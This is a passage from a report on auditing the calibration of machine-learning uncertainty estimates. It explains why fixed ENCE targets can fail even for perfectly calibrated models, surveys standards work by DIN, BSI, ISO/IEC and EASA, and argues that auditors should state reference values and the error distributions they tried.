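If the developer chooses the target and nobody calculates the reference value, even a perfectly calibrated model can miss the target. Suppose a developer uses the ENCE with 20 bins of 100 predictions and sets a target of 0 to 0.05. From Pernot's simulated intervals, we estimate that a perfectly calibrated model would miss this target about three times out of four under normal errors and almost always under t_s(6) errors.

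Standards bodies have begun to address the subject. DIN's *Uncertainty quantification in machine learning* (2024), a German specification, has clauses on calibration and overconfidence. It lists common metrics in an annex marked "informative", so the list isn't itself a requirement. BSI's *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*, a proposal for an international specification, says that related ISO/IEC standards don't cover the subject in detail and calls for "objectively verifiable criteria". In May 2026, the Serbian standards institute still listed ISO/IEC's specification of the same name (2024) as an approved project rather than a published document.

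The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025 (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). Auditors of aircraft systems should check whether those specifications set their own requirements.

Explanatory material leaves the same gap. Levene, a scientist at the National Physical Laboratory, writes in the blog post *Calibration in machine learning* that a calibrated model's points on a reliability diagram should fall on the diagonal "or close enough to it". How close is enough depends on the number of cases and, for a model that states only a standard deviation, often on D. Until a standard settles this, an audit report should state the reference value, how the auditor obtained it and which error distributions the auditor tried.
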